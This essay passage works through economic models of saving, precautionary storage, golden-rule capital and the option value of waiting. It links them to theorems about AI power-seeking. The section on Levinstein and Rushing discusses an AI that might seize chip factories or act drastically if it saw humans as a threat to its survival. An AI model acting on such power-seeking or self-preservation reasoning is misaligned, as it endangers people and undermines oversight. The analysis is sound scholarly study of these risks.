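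Samuelson's point seems right, so selection can't support the claim that most agents have reason to accumulate. It may still support a prediction about which agents will hold most of the resources, but that prediction depends on what the agents can choose. In a later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let traders decide how much to save as well as how to invest it. If traders can insure against every risk and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, the traders with the best combination of patience and accurate beliefs survive. The curvature of their utility functions makes no difference, because a cautious trader who invests for slower growth can make up for it by saving more.

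### When holding more is wasteful for every goal

Seed always grew by 50%, however much the farmer had. In practice, the tenth tractor on a farm usually adds less than the first, and every tractor wears out. Suppose that each period, a stock of k units produces √k units of output and 10% of the stock wears out. To keep the stock constant, the agent has to replace what wears out, and it can consume the rest of the output.

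| Stock held constant | Output | Worn out | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Consumption is highest at a stock of 25, which economists call the *golden rule* stock. An agent that holds 64 consumes no more than one that holds 4. At 100, the agent spends its entire output on repairs.

The economist Edmund Phelps conjectured that holding too much is a mistake whatever consumption is for, and Tjalling Koopmans gave a proof, which Phelps published in 1965. Ray states the result for a stock that may vary over time in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*. If the stock eventually stays above the golden rule level by at least some fixed margin, another plan from the same starting point gives at least as much consumption in every period and more in at least one.

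Suppose an agent's stock never falls below 26. It could consume one extra unit today and hold one unit less from then on. That unit would have added less than 0.1 to output each period, but offsetting its depreciation would have used 0.1. So the agent can consume more today and slightly more in every later period. An agent that holds a constant 64 could do much better by consuming 39 extra units at once and 2.5 per period afterwards.

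This convergence result runs in the opposite direction from Radner's, because it gives every agent that prefers more consumption to less a reason to stop accumulating, regardless of β and ρ. It doesn't apply to a household that enjoys wealth for its own sake, or to an agent with a final-state goal, such as having the largest possible stock in period 1,000. An agent with that goal should consume nothing and let its stock climb towards 100. It can therefore matter more whether an agent wants to enjoy something along the way or have it at the end than what that thing is.

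An extra unit of stock has a one-period return factor of R = 0.9 + 1/(2√k), where k is the current stock. R is 1.15 at a stock of 4, exactly 1 at the golden rule and about 0.96 at 64. The same physical good therefore compounds until the agent's stock reaches the golden rule level, and spoils beyond it. An impatient agent stops accumulating when βR = 1, well before the golden rule. With β = 0.95, it stops at a stock of about 10.7.

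Ray quotes the economist Tapan Mitra, who sees little use for the theorem when agents discount the future and returns diminish, because impatient agents stop so early. Ray asks what happens when returns don't always diminish, for example because a factory is useless until it is nearly complete. If an agent's best plan settles at a constant stock, that stock is still no higher than the golden-rule stock (or the lowest one, if there are several). The best plan always settles if each extra unit of consumption is worth even slightly less than the one before.

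Without that assumption, an agent can have good reason to stay above the golden rule forever. In Ray's example, the golden rule stock is 1, and an agent that holds it can consume a little less than 1 unit every period. But this agent gets almost nothing from consuming that little and wants to consume about 1.85 units at once. Output jumps just below a stock of 2, so an agent with 2 units can save everything for one period, reach 2.95, and then produce enough to consume 1.85 units and still have 2 left. By repeating this, it consumes the amount it wants every other period and never goes below 2, though its average consumption is lower than at the golden rule. Ray proves that examples like this exist whenever β is above about 0.755.

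## The view that uncertainty gives reason to store even at a loss

In the simplest models of saving, an agent with a steady income and βR below 1 uses up its store and never builds another. Yet people keep spare food, fuel and cash at home, though these tend to lose value over time. One explanation is that they don't know what they will earn or need next year. A stored unit is worth much more in a bad year than in an ordinary one, so it can be worth keeping even if part of it spoils first.

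### Storing for a bad year

Suppose an agent lives for two periods, has logarithmic utility (ρ = 1) and weights both periods equally (β = 1). It earns 1 unit today, and a tenth of anything it stores will spoil by tomorrow. If it is certain to earn 1 unit tomorrow too, it stores nothing, because each unit stored would leave only 0.9 of a unit tomorrow.

Now suppose it will earn either 0.2 or 1.8 tomorrow, with equal probability. The average is still 1. With log utility, an extra unit is worth 1/c to an agent that consumes c, so the best amount to store, s, satisfies:

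**1/(1 − s) = 0.9 × ½ × [1/(0.2 + 0.9s) + 1/(1.8 + 0.9s)]**

The left side is the value of a little more consumption today, and the right side is the average value of what would remain of it tomorrow. The solution is about 0.24, so the agent consumes 0.76 today and either 0.41 or 2.01 tomorrow. The store doubles what the agent has to live on if tomorrow turns out badly, but the agent would have been better off storing nothing if tomorrow turns out well.

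The agent would store something even if much more of what it stored spoiled. Before it stores anything, an extra unit is worth 1 today. An extra unit tomorrow will be worth 5 in the bad case and about 0.56 in the good case, or 2.78 on average. If a fraction R of the stored resource survives, the first unit is worth storing when R × 2.78 is more than 1, which means that more than 36% must survive.

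### Prudence

Economists call this extra storage *precautionary saving*. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, found that an agent's dislike of risk isn't enough to produce it, and Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, reached a closely related result. The agent must also be prudent, meaning that the third derivative of its utility function is positive. Log utility meets this condition because its third derivative is 2/c³, which is positive whenever consumption, c, is positive.

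An agent whose utility function has a third derivative of zero can dislike risk without storing more because of it. One such function is 2c − c²/2, which makes an extra unit worth 2 − c (as long as c is below 2). If tomorrow's income is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, an extra unit tomorrow is worth 1.8 or 0.2, which averages 1, the same as if the agent were certain to earn 1. The agent therefore stores nothing when a tenth of what it stored would spoil, even though it would accept a certain income of about 0.72 to be rid of the risk.

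Kimball (1989) introduced the term "prudence" in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* for the tendency to prepare for uncertainty, as distinct from the dislike of it. He measures prudence as −u‴/u″, just as economists measure absolute risk aversion as −u″/u′. If an agent has constant relative risk aversion ρ, its prudence at consumption c is (ρ + 1)/c, so every risk-averse agent of this kind is prudent.

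Kimball then asks how large a certain loss of future income would make the agent save as much as the risk does. For small risks, the answer is roughly half the variance times the agent's prudence. In our first example the variance is 0.64 and prudence at an income of 1 is 2, which gives a loss of 0.64. The risk in this example isn't small, but the formula is exact for log utility with two equally likely incomes. The agent therefore decides whether to store a first unit as if it were certain to earn only 0.36 tomorrow, which explains the 36% figure. It would accept as little as 0.6 for certain in place of the gamble, and this is higher than 0.36 because its prudence is stronger than its risk aversion.

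An agent that isn't prudent may still store something if it can't borrow. Suppose the agent with utility 2c − c²/2 lives for three periods. It earns 1 in the first, either 0.2 or 1.8 in the second, and 1 in the third, and stored goods don't spoil. If it can borrow without interest, it stores nothing in the first period, because in a bad second period it can borrow 0.4 and consume 0.6 in each of the last two. If it can't borrow, a bad second period would leave it with 0.2 plus whatever it had stored, so it stores about 0.11 in the first period. Even if a tenth of the store spoils each period, it stores about 0.05.

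### The target stock

An agent with many periods ahead has to balance its fear of a bad year against its impatience. Carroll (1992) argues that this gives an impatient but prudent consumer a target level of wealth. The consumer tries to save when below the target, because fear is stronger there, and spends when above it, because impatience is stronger. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, credit Angus Deaton with the term "buffer stock", which he used in 1991 for the savings of impatient people who can't borrow. Carroll's 1992 simulations produced similar behaviour without a ban on borrowing.

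A simple case has an exact solution. Suppose an agent with log utility and a discount factor of β = 0.96 earns 1 unit per period, but each period has some chance of losing its income forever. If it does, it lives on its store, consuming 4% of what remains each period. The table shows the store it aims to have left after consuming, while it still has an income.

| Return factor | No risk | 1% risk each period | 5% risk each period |
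|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.90 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| R = 0.95 | 0 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| R = 1.00 | 0 | 4.8 | 13.6 |
| R = 1.03 | 0 | 17.3 | 48.7 |

With a 5% risk and R = 0.95, the agent keeps 6.2 units in store. About 0.31 units spoil each period, so it must use nearly a third of its income to replace them and can consume only 0.69 units.

The agent avoids consuming more now because an extra unit would be very valuable if it lost its income. Its consumption would then drop to about 0.24, making an extra unit worth 2.9 times as much as it is now. An extra unit next period has a 95% chance of being worth the same as now and a 5% chance of being worth 2.9 times as much, for an average of about 1.096. Multiplying by βR, which is 0.912, gives 1, so the agent gains nothing by shifting a little consumption between periods.

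None of these agents would have a lasting reason to hold anything without the risk, but the return factor still determines whether an agent facing it holds 4 periods' income or nearly 50. As the return approaches about 4.2%, where βR equals 1, the target grows without limit, which agrees with the earlier results about endless accumulation.

Some risks don't lead an agent to store anything. According to Carroll and Shanker, Deaton showed that impatient people who can't borrow hold no savings if every change in their income is permanent. Suppose our agent's income permanently rises or falls by 20% each period, but never disappears. The agent will consume its whole income if βR times the average of (income growth)^(−ρ) is below 1. With R = 0.95, this product is 0.95. Carroll (2004), in an earlier version of the paper with Shanker, also attributes this condition to Deaton. A temporary store does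 little for an agent whose income has fallen permanently, unless the fall is severe.

### When a target exists

Carroll and Shanker prove that a target exists in a more general model. Each period, the agent's normal income is multiplied by a growth factor G and a random permanent shock ψ that averages 1. Its actual income varies around this level, and in any period there is a small probability ℘ that it earns nothing. The target is a ratio of the agent's resources, including current income, to its normal income.

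The conditions compare other quantities with A = (βR)^(1/ρ), the factor by which consumption would grow each period without risk. The last column uses figures from Carroll (2023), another version of the paper: β = 0.96, R = 1.04, ρ = 2, G = 1.03, a 0.5% chance of earning nothing, and permanent shocks with a standard deviation of about 10%.

| Condition | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
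| Weak return impatience | Fear of earning nothing doesn't make the agent postpone nearly all consumption | ℘^(1/ρ) × A/R < 1 | 0.07 |
| Finite value of autarky | Consuming its normal income forever would give the agent a finite total utility | β × average of (Gψ)^(1−ρ) < 1 | 0.94 |
| Growth impatience | A very rich agent's resources grow more slowly than normal income does on average | A/G < 1 | 0.97 |
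| Strong growth impatience | A very rich agent expects its ratio of resources to normal income to fall | A × average of 1/(Gψ) < 1 | 0.98 |

An individual target exists if the first, second and fourth conditions hold. When normal income is constant, both growth conditions reduce to βR < 1. When normal income grows, the agent can have a target even if βR is slightly above 1, because it expects to be richer later and so has less reason to save now. But its target is a multiple of that growing income, so its store can keep growing.

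If the permanent shocks had four times the variance, strong growth impatience would fail (the figure would be about 1.01) and individual agents would have no target ratio of resources to income. Some agents would have very high ratios because their incomes had collapsed. But they would earn only a small part of the population's total income, so total resources could still settle at a stable multiple of total income. Carroll and Shanker show that ordinary growth impatience and the first two conditions are enough for this.

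None of the conditions requires the store to compound. Carroll calculates that, with β = 0.96, ρ = 2 and a 10% chance of earning nothing, weak return impatience fails only if the store loses more than about 90% of its contents each period. An agent always keeps something if it might have no income next period and consuming nothing would be infinitely bad for it.

### When the store itself is at risk

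So far, the agent has known what share of its store would spoil. Sandmo considers what happens when the agent doesn't know this, and uses the answer to reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. The economist Kenneth Boulding expected someone with an uncertain job to save more than someone with a safe one. Alfred Marshall thought insecurity discouraged saving, because peasants who saw a neighbour robbed of his savings would decide to enjoy what they had while they could.

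Boulding was discussing risk to income, which makes a store useful as the one thing the agent can count on. Marshall was discussing risk to the store itself. An agent that saves more then has more to lose, which is a reason to save less, but it may also want to save more so that it will have enough left if things go badly.

Which effect is stronger depends on the curvature of the agent's utility function. Suppose an agent has 100 sacks of grain, two periods to live and no other income, and weighs the periods equally. The table shows how many sacks it stores if it is certain to lose 45% of what it stores, and if it has an equal chance of losing none or 90%.

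| Curvature | Certain loss of 45% | Equal chance of losing 0% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 35 | 30 |
| ρ = 1 | 50 | 50 |
| ρ = 2 | 57 | 70 |

The average loss is the same in both columns. Sandmo shows that when curvature is constant, as it is here, more risk to the store reduces saving if ρ is below 1 and increases it if ρ is above 1. The effect of a higher return on the share saved also changes direction at ρ = 1.

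An agent with other income is less afraid of losing its store. Suppose that in our first two-period example, the agent faces a 10% chance of losing its whole store to thieves instead of a certain loss of a tenth. It then stores about 0.22 instead of 0.24. If thieves strike only in bad years, with a 20% chance in each, the average chance of theft is still 10%, but the agent stores 0.20 because it may lose its store just when its income is low.

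Sandmo therefore warns against testing for precautionary saving by comparing farmers and business owners with employees. Farmers and business owners have less predictable incomes and tend to save more, but their future income depends partly on what they save and invest. The comparison therefore tests the effect of risk to the store, for which the theory makes no clear prediction.

### Plans that survive surprises

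Philosophers have a similar argument for why agents seek power. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) describes two people on their way to catch a flight, only one of whom could pay for a cab if the bus failed. The cash makes that person more powerful because their plan can still succeed if something unexpected happens. Turner and colleagues' POWER measures how well an agent could do with many different goals, whereas this example keeps the goal the same and varies the circumstances, as the models of precautionary saving do.

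Suppose missing a flight would cost a traveller €400, a cab costs €40, and the bus to the airport breaks down 5% of the time. Having €40 on hand saves the traveller €360 if the bus breaks down, or €18 on average. So even if cash lost value before the trip, it would be worth setting aside up to €58 to have €40 on the day. The traveller doesn't need to be prudent in Kimball's sense, or even risk-averse, because anything less than €40 won't pay for the cab. But a second €40 adds no such benefit unless something else could go wrong.

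Levinstein and Rushing use "power" in three senses: controlling things that people need, being in a good position to achieve one's own goal whatever happens, and being in a good position to achieve many different goals. They think a capable AI with a distant goal would seek the second kind, but that this wouldn't necessarily lead it to seek control over things that people need. What makes a plan robust depends on the goal and on what the agent can already do. A car, for example, won't help someone get to work on time if they can't drive.

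One of their examples is an AI that wants to calculate digits of π. It might try to take over the factories that make computer chips, but keeping a working economy going might be safer, since people could then repair the factories, improve the chips and recover from disasters. The AI would be relying on a supply of resources that it neither owned nor stored.

Levinstein and Rushing accept that such an AI might still take drastic action if it saw humans as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a material that people also needed. They estimate a probability of about 25% that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatened humanity's existence. But their argument weakens the inference that an agent that needs to be ready for surprises will gather as much as it can.

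### Insurance, borrowing and sharing

The traveller needs cash only because the driver wants to be paid immediately. If they had a credit card, or a friend who could give them a lift, they could leave the €40 at home. More generally, an agent that can get resources when something goes wrong has less reason to hold them beforehand.

Insurance can entirely remove the reason to store at a loss. Suppose the agent in our two-period example agrees to pay an insurer 0.8 in a good year and receive 0.8 in a bad one. It is then certain to have 1 unit tomorrow and stores nothing. This is much better than relying on its own store, which left it with only 0.41 in a bad year and lost a tenth of its contents either way.

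Agents can also insure each other. If two agents with independent incomes agree to share them equally, both have a bad year at the same time only a quarter of the time, and each stores about 0.15 instead of 0.24. If ten agents share, they store nothing, because their average income is predictable enough that storing isn't worth the 10% loss.

Sharing works poorly if everyone has a bad year at once, as in a drought. Money in a bank doesn't help either if nobody has grain to sell, so the group needs a physical store of grain. Sandmo similarly argues that a closed economy can save only by holding real capital, whatever promises its members make to each other.

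In Carroll and Shanker's model, an agent that might never earn anything again won't borrow, because it can't be sure of repaying even a small loan and consuming nothing would be infinitely bad for it. It therefore always keeps a store of its own. If the risk were less extreme, the agent could borrow some.

All these arrangements also depend on other agents keeping their promises. An AI that others didn't trust, or that planned to harm them, might have to rely on its own reserves. But needing others' trust could also give an AI a reason to stay on good terms with people. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI without a body might want humans around to trade with.

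### How much precaution is enough

For most of the utility functions economists use, precaution matters less as an agent gets richer. With log utility, a risk of gaining or losing 0.8 makes an agent that expects to consume 1 unit save as if it would certainly lose 0.64. An agent that expects to consume 10 units saves as if it would lose only 0.064. Carroll argues that an increase in risk most changes the behaviour of people with moderate wealth, because the poor can cut their consumption little further and the risk matters little to the rich.

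The main exception is exponential utility, for which prudence is the same at every level of consumption. Wang (2003), in *Caballero Meets Bewley*, shows that an agent with such utility saves a fixed amount out of precaution each period, however rich it is, and spends a fixed amount out of impatience. Its store tends to grow forever if the first amount is larger and to shrink if the second is larger, and it has no target in either case. When everyone in Wang's economy has such utility, the interest rate settles where the two amounts cancel.

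Açıkgöz (2016), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium in Bewley Economies*, proves that the store has an upper limit whenever βR is below 1 and absolute risk aversion falls towards zero as consumption rises. The result covers stores that spoil as well as those that compound. It does not cover exponential utility, under which the rich dislike a given gamble as much as the poor do. This attitude to risk seems unrealistic for people, but we have less reason to rule it out for an agent with unfamiliar goals.

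An agent that cares only about its chance of success may also want more and more reserves. Suppose a machine needs one working pump to finish a task worth 1,000 units to it, and each pump has an independent 5% chance of failing. The first spare pump is worth 47.5 units, the second about 2.4 and the third about 0.12. If each spare takes 1 unit of value to maintain, the machine should keep two, and if each takes 0.1, it should keep three. If the machine can get and keep spares without giving up anything, it always has a reason to add another, because each one still helps a little. Bostrom's paperclip maker likewise always has a reason to check its count again.

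## The view that it can pay to wait before acquiring

In models of precautionary saving, uncertainty is a reason to acquire resources in advance. But the same uncertainty can be a reason to wait when acquiring them means doing something that is hard to reverse. Someone who stores grain for a bad year can change their mind and eat it, but if they drain a marsh to grow more grain, they can't easily restore the marsh.

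### Steps an agent can't undo

Economists first studied this problem in environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity, which is a reason to restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

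Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a two-period example. A project costs 1 unit, can't be undone, and returns either 4 units or nothing with equal probability, so starting it now is worth 1 unit on average. By the next period, the agent will know what the project will return. An agent that waits will start the project only if it will return 4 units, so it gains 3 units half the time, or 1.5 on average. Because this gain comes one period later, it is discounted by β, so waiting is worth 1.5β, which is better than starting now if β is above 2/3. With β = 0.95, waiting is worth 1.425.

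An agent that forgot it was going to learn something would see no reason to wait. It would expect to gain the same 1 unit a period later, which is worth only 0.95 today. The difference between 1.425 and 0.95 is the *quasi-option value*, or the value of being able to learn before deciding, given that the agent waits:

**quasi-option value = average of the best result in each case − best of the average results**

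Fisher (1997) proves in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the value of being able to learn the facts before choosing can't be negative. An agent that chooses after learning the facts can still make whatever choice it would have made beforehand, so on average it does at least as well. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is risk-averse.

But the quasi-option value can be positive even when the agent should start now. With β = 0.6, it is 0.3, yet waiting is worth 0.9 and starting now is worth 1. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, use a different measure, which subtracts what the agent could get by deciding now. The agent should wait if this measure is positive. In this example, it is 0.425 when β = 0.95 and zero when β = 0.6. Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent, but Traeger shows that they can differ,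 as they do here.

### How long to wait

Often there is no date by which an agent will know everything. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a general principle for such cases, which is to invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of what one would learn by waiting.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, turn this into an exact rule. Their agent can pay a fixed cost at any time to get something whose value, V, rises and falls at random. It can't get the money back afterwards. If it waits and V rises, it can still buy, and if V falls, it doesn't have to. Dixit and Pindyck compare this to owning a call option, which gives an investor the right to buy a share at a fixed price but no obligation to do so. The agent should act when:

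**V ≥ b/(b − 1) × cost**

**b = 1/2 − (r − q)/σ² + √(((r − q)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²)**

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of V, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The payout, q, is what the agent misses each year by not owning the resource, such as an orchard's fruit, as a share of V. While the agent waits, V changes at an average rate of r − q a year.

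With r = q = 4% and σ = 20%, b is 2, so the agent should wait until the resource is worth twice what it costs.

Suppose a resource costs 100 and is worth 100 today. Buying it now gains nothing. If the agent waits to buy until the value first reaches some higher level T, it will gain T − 100. But this gain may come much later or not at all, so today it is worth only (100/T)^b as much. With b = 2, a plan to buy at 150 is worth about 22, a plan to buy at 200 is worth 25, and a plan to buy at 300 is worth about 22. The best plan is to buy at 200, so the right to buy the resource is worth 25, even though exercising that right today would gain nothing.

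An agent that follows this plan has only an even chance of ever getting the resource, because the value neither rises nor falls on average and half the time never reaches 200. A sensible agent may therefore never buy a resource, even if it was at times worth more than it cost.

The threshold is higher when the value is more volatile. With r and q still at 4%, it is about 1.4 times the cost if σ is 10% and 3.7 times if σ is 40%. An agent that hasn't bought yet can benefit from a bigger rise but isn't hurt by a bigger fall. McDonald and Siegel add that this can change for risk-averse investors, who may want a higher return from an asset whose value moves with the rest of the market.

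Some firms seem to wait like this. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares investments by Canadian copper mines with the copper price at which the theory implies they should expand, and finds that the theory explains both the size and timing of the investments well.

### Resources that grow, leak away or attract rivals

The threshold also depends on what happens to a resource before anyone claims it. The table shows the minimum ratio of value to cost at which the agent should acquire a resource, assuming an interest rate of 4%.

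| Average yearly change in value while unclaimed | No volatility | σ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3% | 4 | 6.4 |
| Grows by 2% | 2 | 3.4 |
| No change | 1 | 2 |
| Shrinks by 5% | 1 | 1.33 |
| Shrinks by 25% | 1 | 1.08 |

Growth is a reason to wait even without uncertainty. A young forest that grows by 2% a year gets more valuable by itself, while the money the agent would have spent on it earns 4% in the bank. As the forest's growth rate approaches the interest rate, the threshold for acquiring it rises without limit, and the agent faces the same problem as the owner of the EverBetter Wine. If the resource is shrinking, the agent should act much sooner, though volatility still gives the agent some reason to wait.

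Compounding favours waiting only when a resource can compound before the agent acquires it. If seed grows only after the agent buys and plants it, the agent loses a harvest by waiting. Spoilage is a reason to wait if the resource would spoil in the agent's barn, but a reason to acquire it sooner if it would spoil in the field.

Patience also has two opposing effects. Suppose a resource's income is steady on average, with σ = 20%, and r is the agent's own discount rate. An agent with a 1% discount rate should wait until the resource is worth 3.7 times its cost, while an agent with a 10% rate should wait only until it is worth 1.6 times its cost. The patient agent has a higher threshold because it loses less by waiting. But it also values future income more, so it should buy once the yearly income reaches about 3.7% of the cost, while the impatient agent should wait until it reaches about 15.6%.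 The patient agent therefore usually acquires the resource first, as Turner and colleagues' conjecture would suggest.

A rival might also take the resource before the agent does. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of losing the whole opportunity has the same effect on the threshold as raising the interest rate by the same amount, if the resource's growth rate stays the same. With r = q = 4% and σ = 20%, a 10% yearly risk lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.46. A 20% risk lowers it to 1.33, the same threshold as if the resource were shrinking by 5% a year with no risk of loss.

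This treats a rival's claim as a chance event, but rivals can plan too. Suppose two identical agents want a resource that costs 100 and goes to whichever claims it first. If one plans to claim it when it is worth 200, the other can claim it at 199. The first then has reason to claim it at 198, and so on, until one of them claims it when it is worth barely more than 100. The race removes nearly all the value of waiting. The agents would do better to draw lots for the exclusive right to buy, because the winner could then wait until the resource is worth 200.

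Omohundro's advice to acquire resources before others do is therefore strongest where claims are insecure. McDonald and Siegel similarly contrast a firm that has a patent with an innovator whose product others can copy. The patent holder can wait for better conditions, but the innovator may have only a short time to make a profit.

### When acquiring creates options

Sometimes an agent has to acquire one thing before it can acquire another. Suppose a plot of land costs 10 units and is worth only 9 as pasture, but its owner will be able to drill for gas next year at a cost of 20. The gas is equally likely to be worth 30 or 10, and everyone will know which by then.

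Buying the land loses 1 unit at first, but it gives the agent a 50% chance of gaining 10 next year. With β = 0.95, this chance is worth 4.75, so buying is worth 3.75 overall. Economists call an opportunity like the gas well a *growth option*. Growth options can justify acquiring something that looks like a poor investment.

But if the land will still be for sale at 10 next year, the agent should wait. It can then buy the land only if the gas turns out to be valuable, which gives it a 50% chance of gaining 9 units, worth about 4.28 today. Buying now is better only if the chance that the land will be unavailable next year is more than about 12%. In practice, the owner would probably raise the price after hearing about the gas, which is another reason to buy early.

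The agent should also buy now if only the owner can find out what the gas is worth, because it would learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original argument concerns information that arrives with time, whether or not the agent goes ahead. The OECD similarly notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual investment rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn more.

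The case for waiting also depends on which change the agent may be unable to make later. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, finds that if an agent may be unable to reduce its investment later, it should invest less now than it would if it could always change its mind. If it may be unable to increase the investment later, it should invest more now. If both are possible, the effect can go either way. For example, a farmer who may never be able to sell a field has reason to buy less land, but one who may never get another chance to buy has reason to buy more.

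### An agent unsure of its own tastes

So far the agent has known what it wants and been unsure only about the world. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers an agent that chooses a menu now and an item from it later. The agent considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. It may also prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

An agent that knew exactly what it would want wouldn't have this second preference. It would value a menu only for its best item, and the best item on a combined menu was already the best item on one of the originals. Kreps shows that, with one further consistency condition, we can describe the agent as if it were unsure of its future tastes:

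**value of a menu = sum, over possible tastes, of the value of the best item for each taste**

*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) illustrates this with someone who doesn't know whether they will want salad or steak for dinner. If the dish they turn out to want is worth 10, the other is worth 2, and each taste is equally likely, a menu with only one dish is worth 6 on average and a menu with both is worth 10. This resembles POWER, which averages over many goals, except that here the agent itself doesn't know what it will want.

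We can't tell from someone's choice of menus how likely they think each taste is. They would value adding a dish with a 50% chance of giving them 8 extra units of enjoyment as much as one with a 10% chance of giving them 40. Ahn and Sarver therefore also look at what people later choose from the menu. They show how to separate the probabilities from the strength of the tastes, and how to identify people who fail to foresee some of their own tastes, such as someone who sees no value in keeping steak on the menu because they have no idea they might want it.

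### Keeping a stock uncommitted

An agent that is unsure what it will want can hold something it can exchange for many other things. Suppose it has 100 units of money and will want either wine or cloth next year, with equal probability. A unit of the good it wants will be worth 1, and a unit of the other will be worth 0.2. If it buys 100 units of wine now, they will be worth 60 on average. If it keeps the money, it can buy whichever good it wants, so it does better as long as the money loses less than 40% of its purchasing power. If it is 90% sure that it will want wine, keeping the money is better only if the loss is less than 8%. An agent can therefore have reason to hold a general-purpose resource even if it loses value faster than a specialised one.

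How specialised a purchase is depends partly on how easily the agent can resell it. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that reversibility is a matter of degree. In Traeger's example with β = 0.95, waiting is worth 1.425 and starting now is worth 1. But the agent would do better to start now if it could recover more than about 90% of its cost next period in the bad case. McDonald and Siegel note that waiting has no value if the agent can always get its money back.

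An agent that uses up a stock gradually may react differently to the prospect of learning more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when agents are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In the standard utility formula, this reluctance corresponds to high curvature.

For example, an agent with 100 sacks of grain has three periods to live and weights them equally. Between the second and third periods, it will lose either none of its remaining grain or 90%, with equal probability. With ρ = 2, it keeps about 77.0 sacks after the first period if it will get no warning. If it will learn in the second period how much it will lose, it keeps about 76.6, because the warning will help it ration the grain better and so lets it eat slightly more now. With ρ = 0.5, the warning makes it keep more,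 about 60.3 sacks instead of 58.9.

Money and energy are the usual examples of resources that keep options open, but an agent may have to close other options to get them. Someone who cuts down an old forest can spend the money from the timber on almost anything except getting the forest back. If they could sell the timber later on the same terms, leaving the forest alone would preserve every option they'd have after cutting it down, plus the option of keeping the forest. The agent that hasn't yet acquired the money would then be in the more powerful position, in Tarsney's sense of inclusion.

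The same can happen in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, where burning a cell for energy permanently destroys its contents. Suppose region A contains four 0s and has a weight of 1, while region H contains four 1s. The agent doesn't yet know how much it cares about H, whose weight is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. If it has to decide now, its best plan is to burn all of H and turn every cell in A into a 1, for a score of 4.

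If the agent can find out H's weight first, it should wait. If the weight is 0, it can still burn H and score 4. If the weight is 0.8, it does better to leave H alone, which gives it 3.2 from H and 2 from A, a total of 5.2. Its average score is then 4.6. It loses nothing by waiting in this universe, unless another agent burns H first.

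## What the power-seeking theorems assume about storage

In the Bit Universe, an agent loses nothing by delaying a decision, because unburned cells and the energy from burned ones don't change while it waits. Other theorems about power-seeking either make different assumptions about storage or leave it out.

The table compares Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems about resources, Turner and colleagues' theorems about POWER, Tarsney's propositions about sets of lotteries, and economists' models of saving.

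| | Resource theorems | POWER theorems | Lottery propositions | Saving models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do stores keep? | Yes, until the agent uses them | No store unless a modeller adds one | No store, only the lotteries available | Any return factor |
| Free disposal? | Yes | Only if the richer position offers a copy of everything in the poorer one | Yes, for a resource to count as power | Usually, since the agent can consume any surplus |
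| Does anything before the end count? | No | Yes, every period | No | Yes, every period |
| Discounting? | None | Any β in Proposition 6.9, none in Theorem 6.13 | None | Yes |
| Whose uncertainty? | Nobody's | Mainly an observer's, about the goal | Mainly an observer's, about the goal | The agent's, about income and returns |

Only the saving models let us choose the return factor. The resource theorems fix it at 1 for anything the agent sets aside. The POWER theorems and lottery propositions start from a set of options and don't model what the agent had to store to get them. They establish what follows if one position offers more options than another, but whether stored resources put an agent in a better position depends on what happens to those resources in storage.

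Time also matters less in some of these models than in others. In Tarsney's decision trees, a plan that spends forty years saving for an outcome is as good as one that gets the same outcome today, unless we describe the two outcomes differently. A saver in an economic model with an annual discount factor of β = 0.95 would value the delayed outcome at about 13% of the immediate one.

### Adding a stock to the POWER theorems

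All three sets of theorems also use finite models, a limit the table leaves out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a finite list of possible resources, Turner and colleagues a finite number of states, and Tarsney a finite tree. Any stock in these models has a maximum size, so they can't reproduce Chamberlain and Wilson's result, in which an agent's stock eventually passes every level. In these models, compounding can matter only by giving the agent more options or letting it reach them sooner.

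If we add a stock to a Markov decision process and give every state a random reward, some agents will get a high reward for holding, say, exactly 70 units. Those agents want the stock partly for its own sake, so their behaviour is poor evidence that the stock is useful as a means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this by assigning no value to resources left in the pool.

One of Turner and colleagues' less prominent results also applies to stocks. If an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − β) times the range of possible rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.95, and an agent can fill or empty a fuel tank in one period. A full tank then gives the agent at most 0.05 more POWER than an empty one. If the agent can fill or empty only a tenth of the tank per period, the change takes ten periods and the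 limit rises to 0.5.

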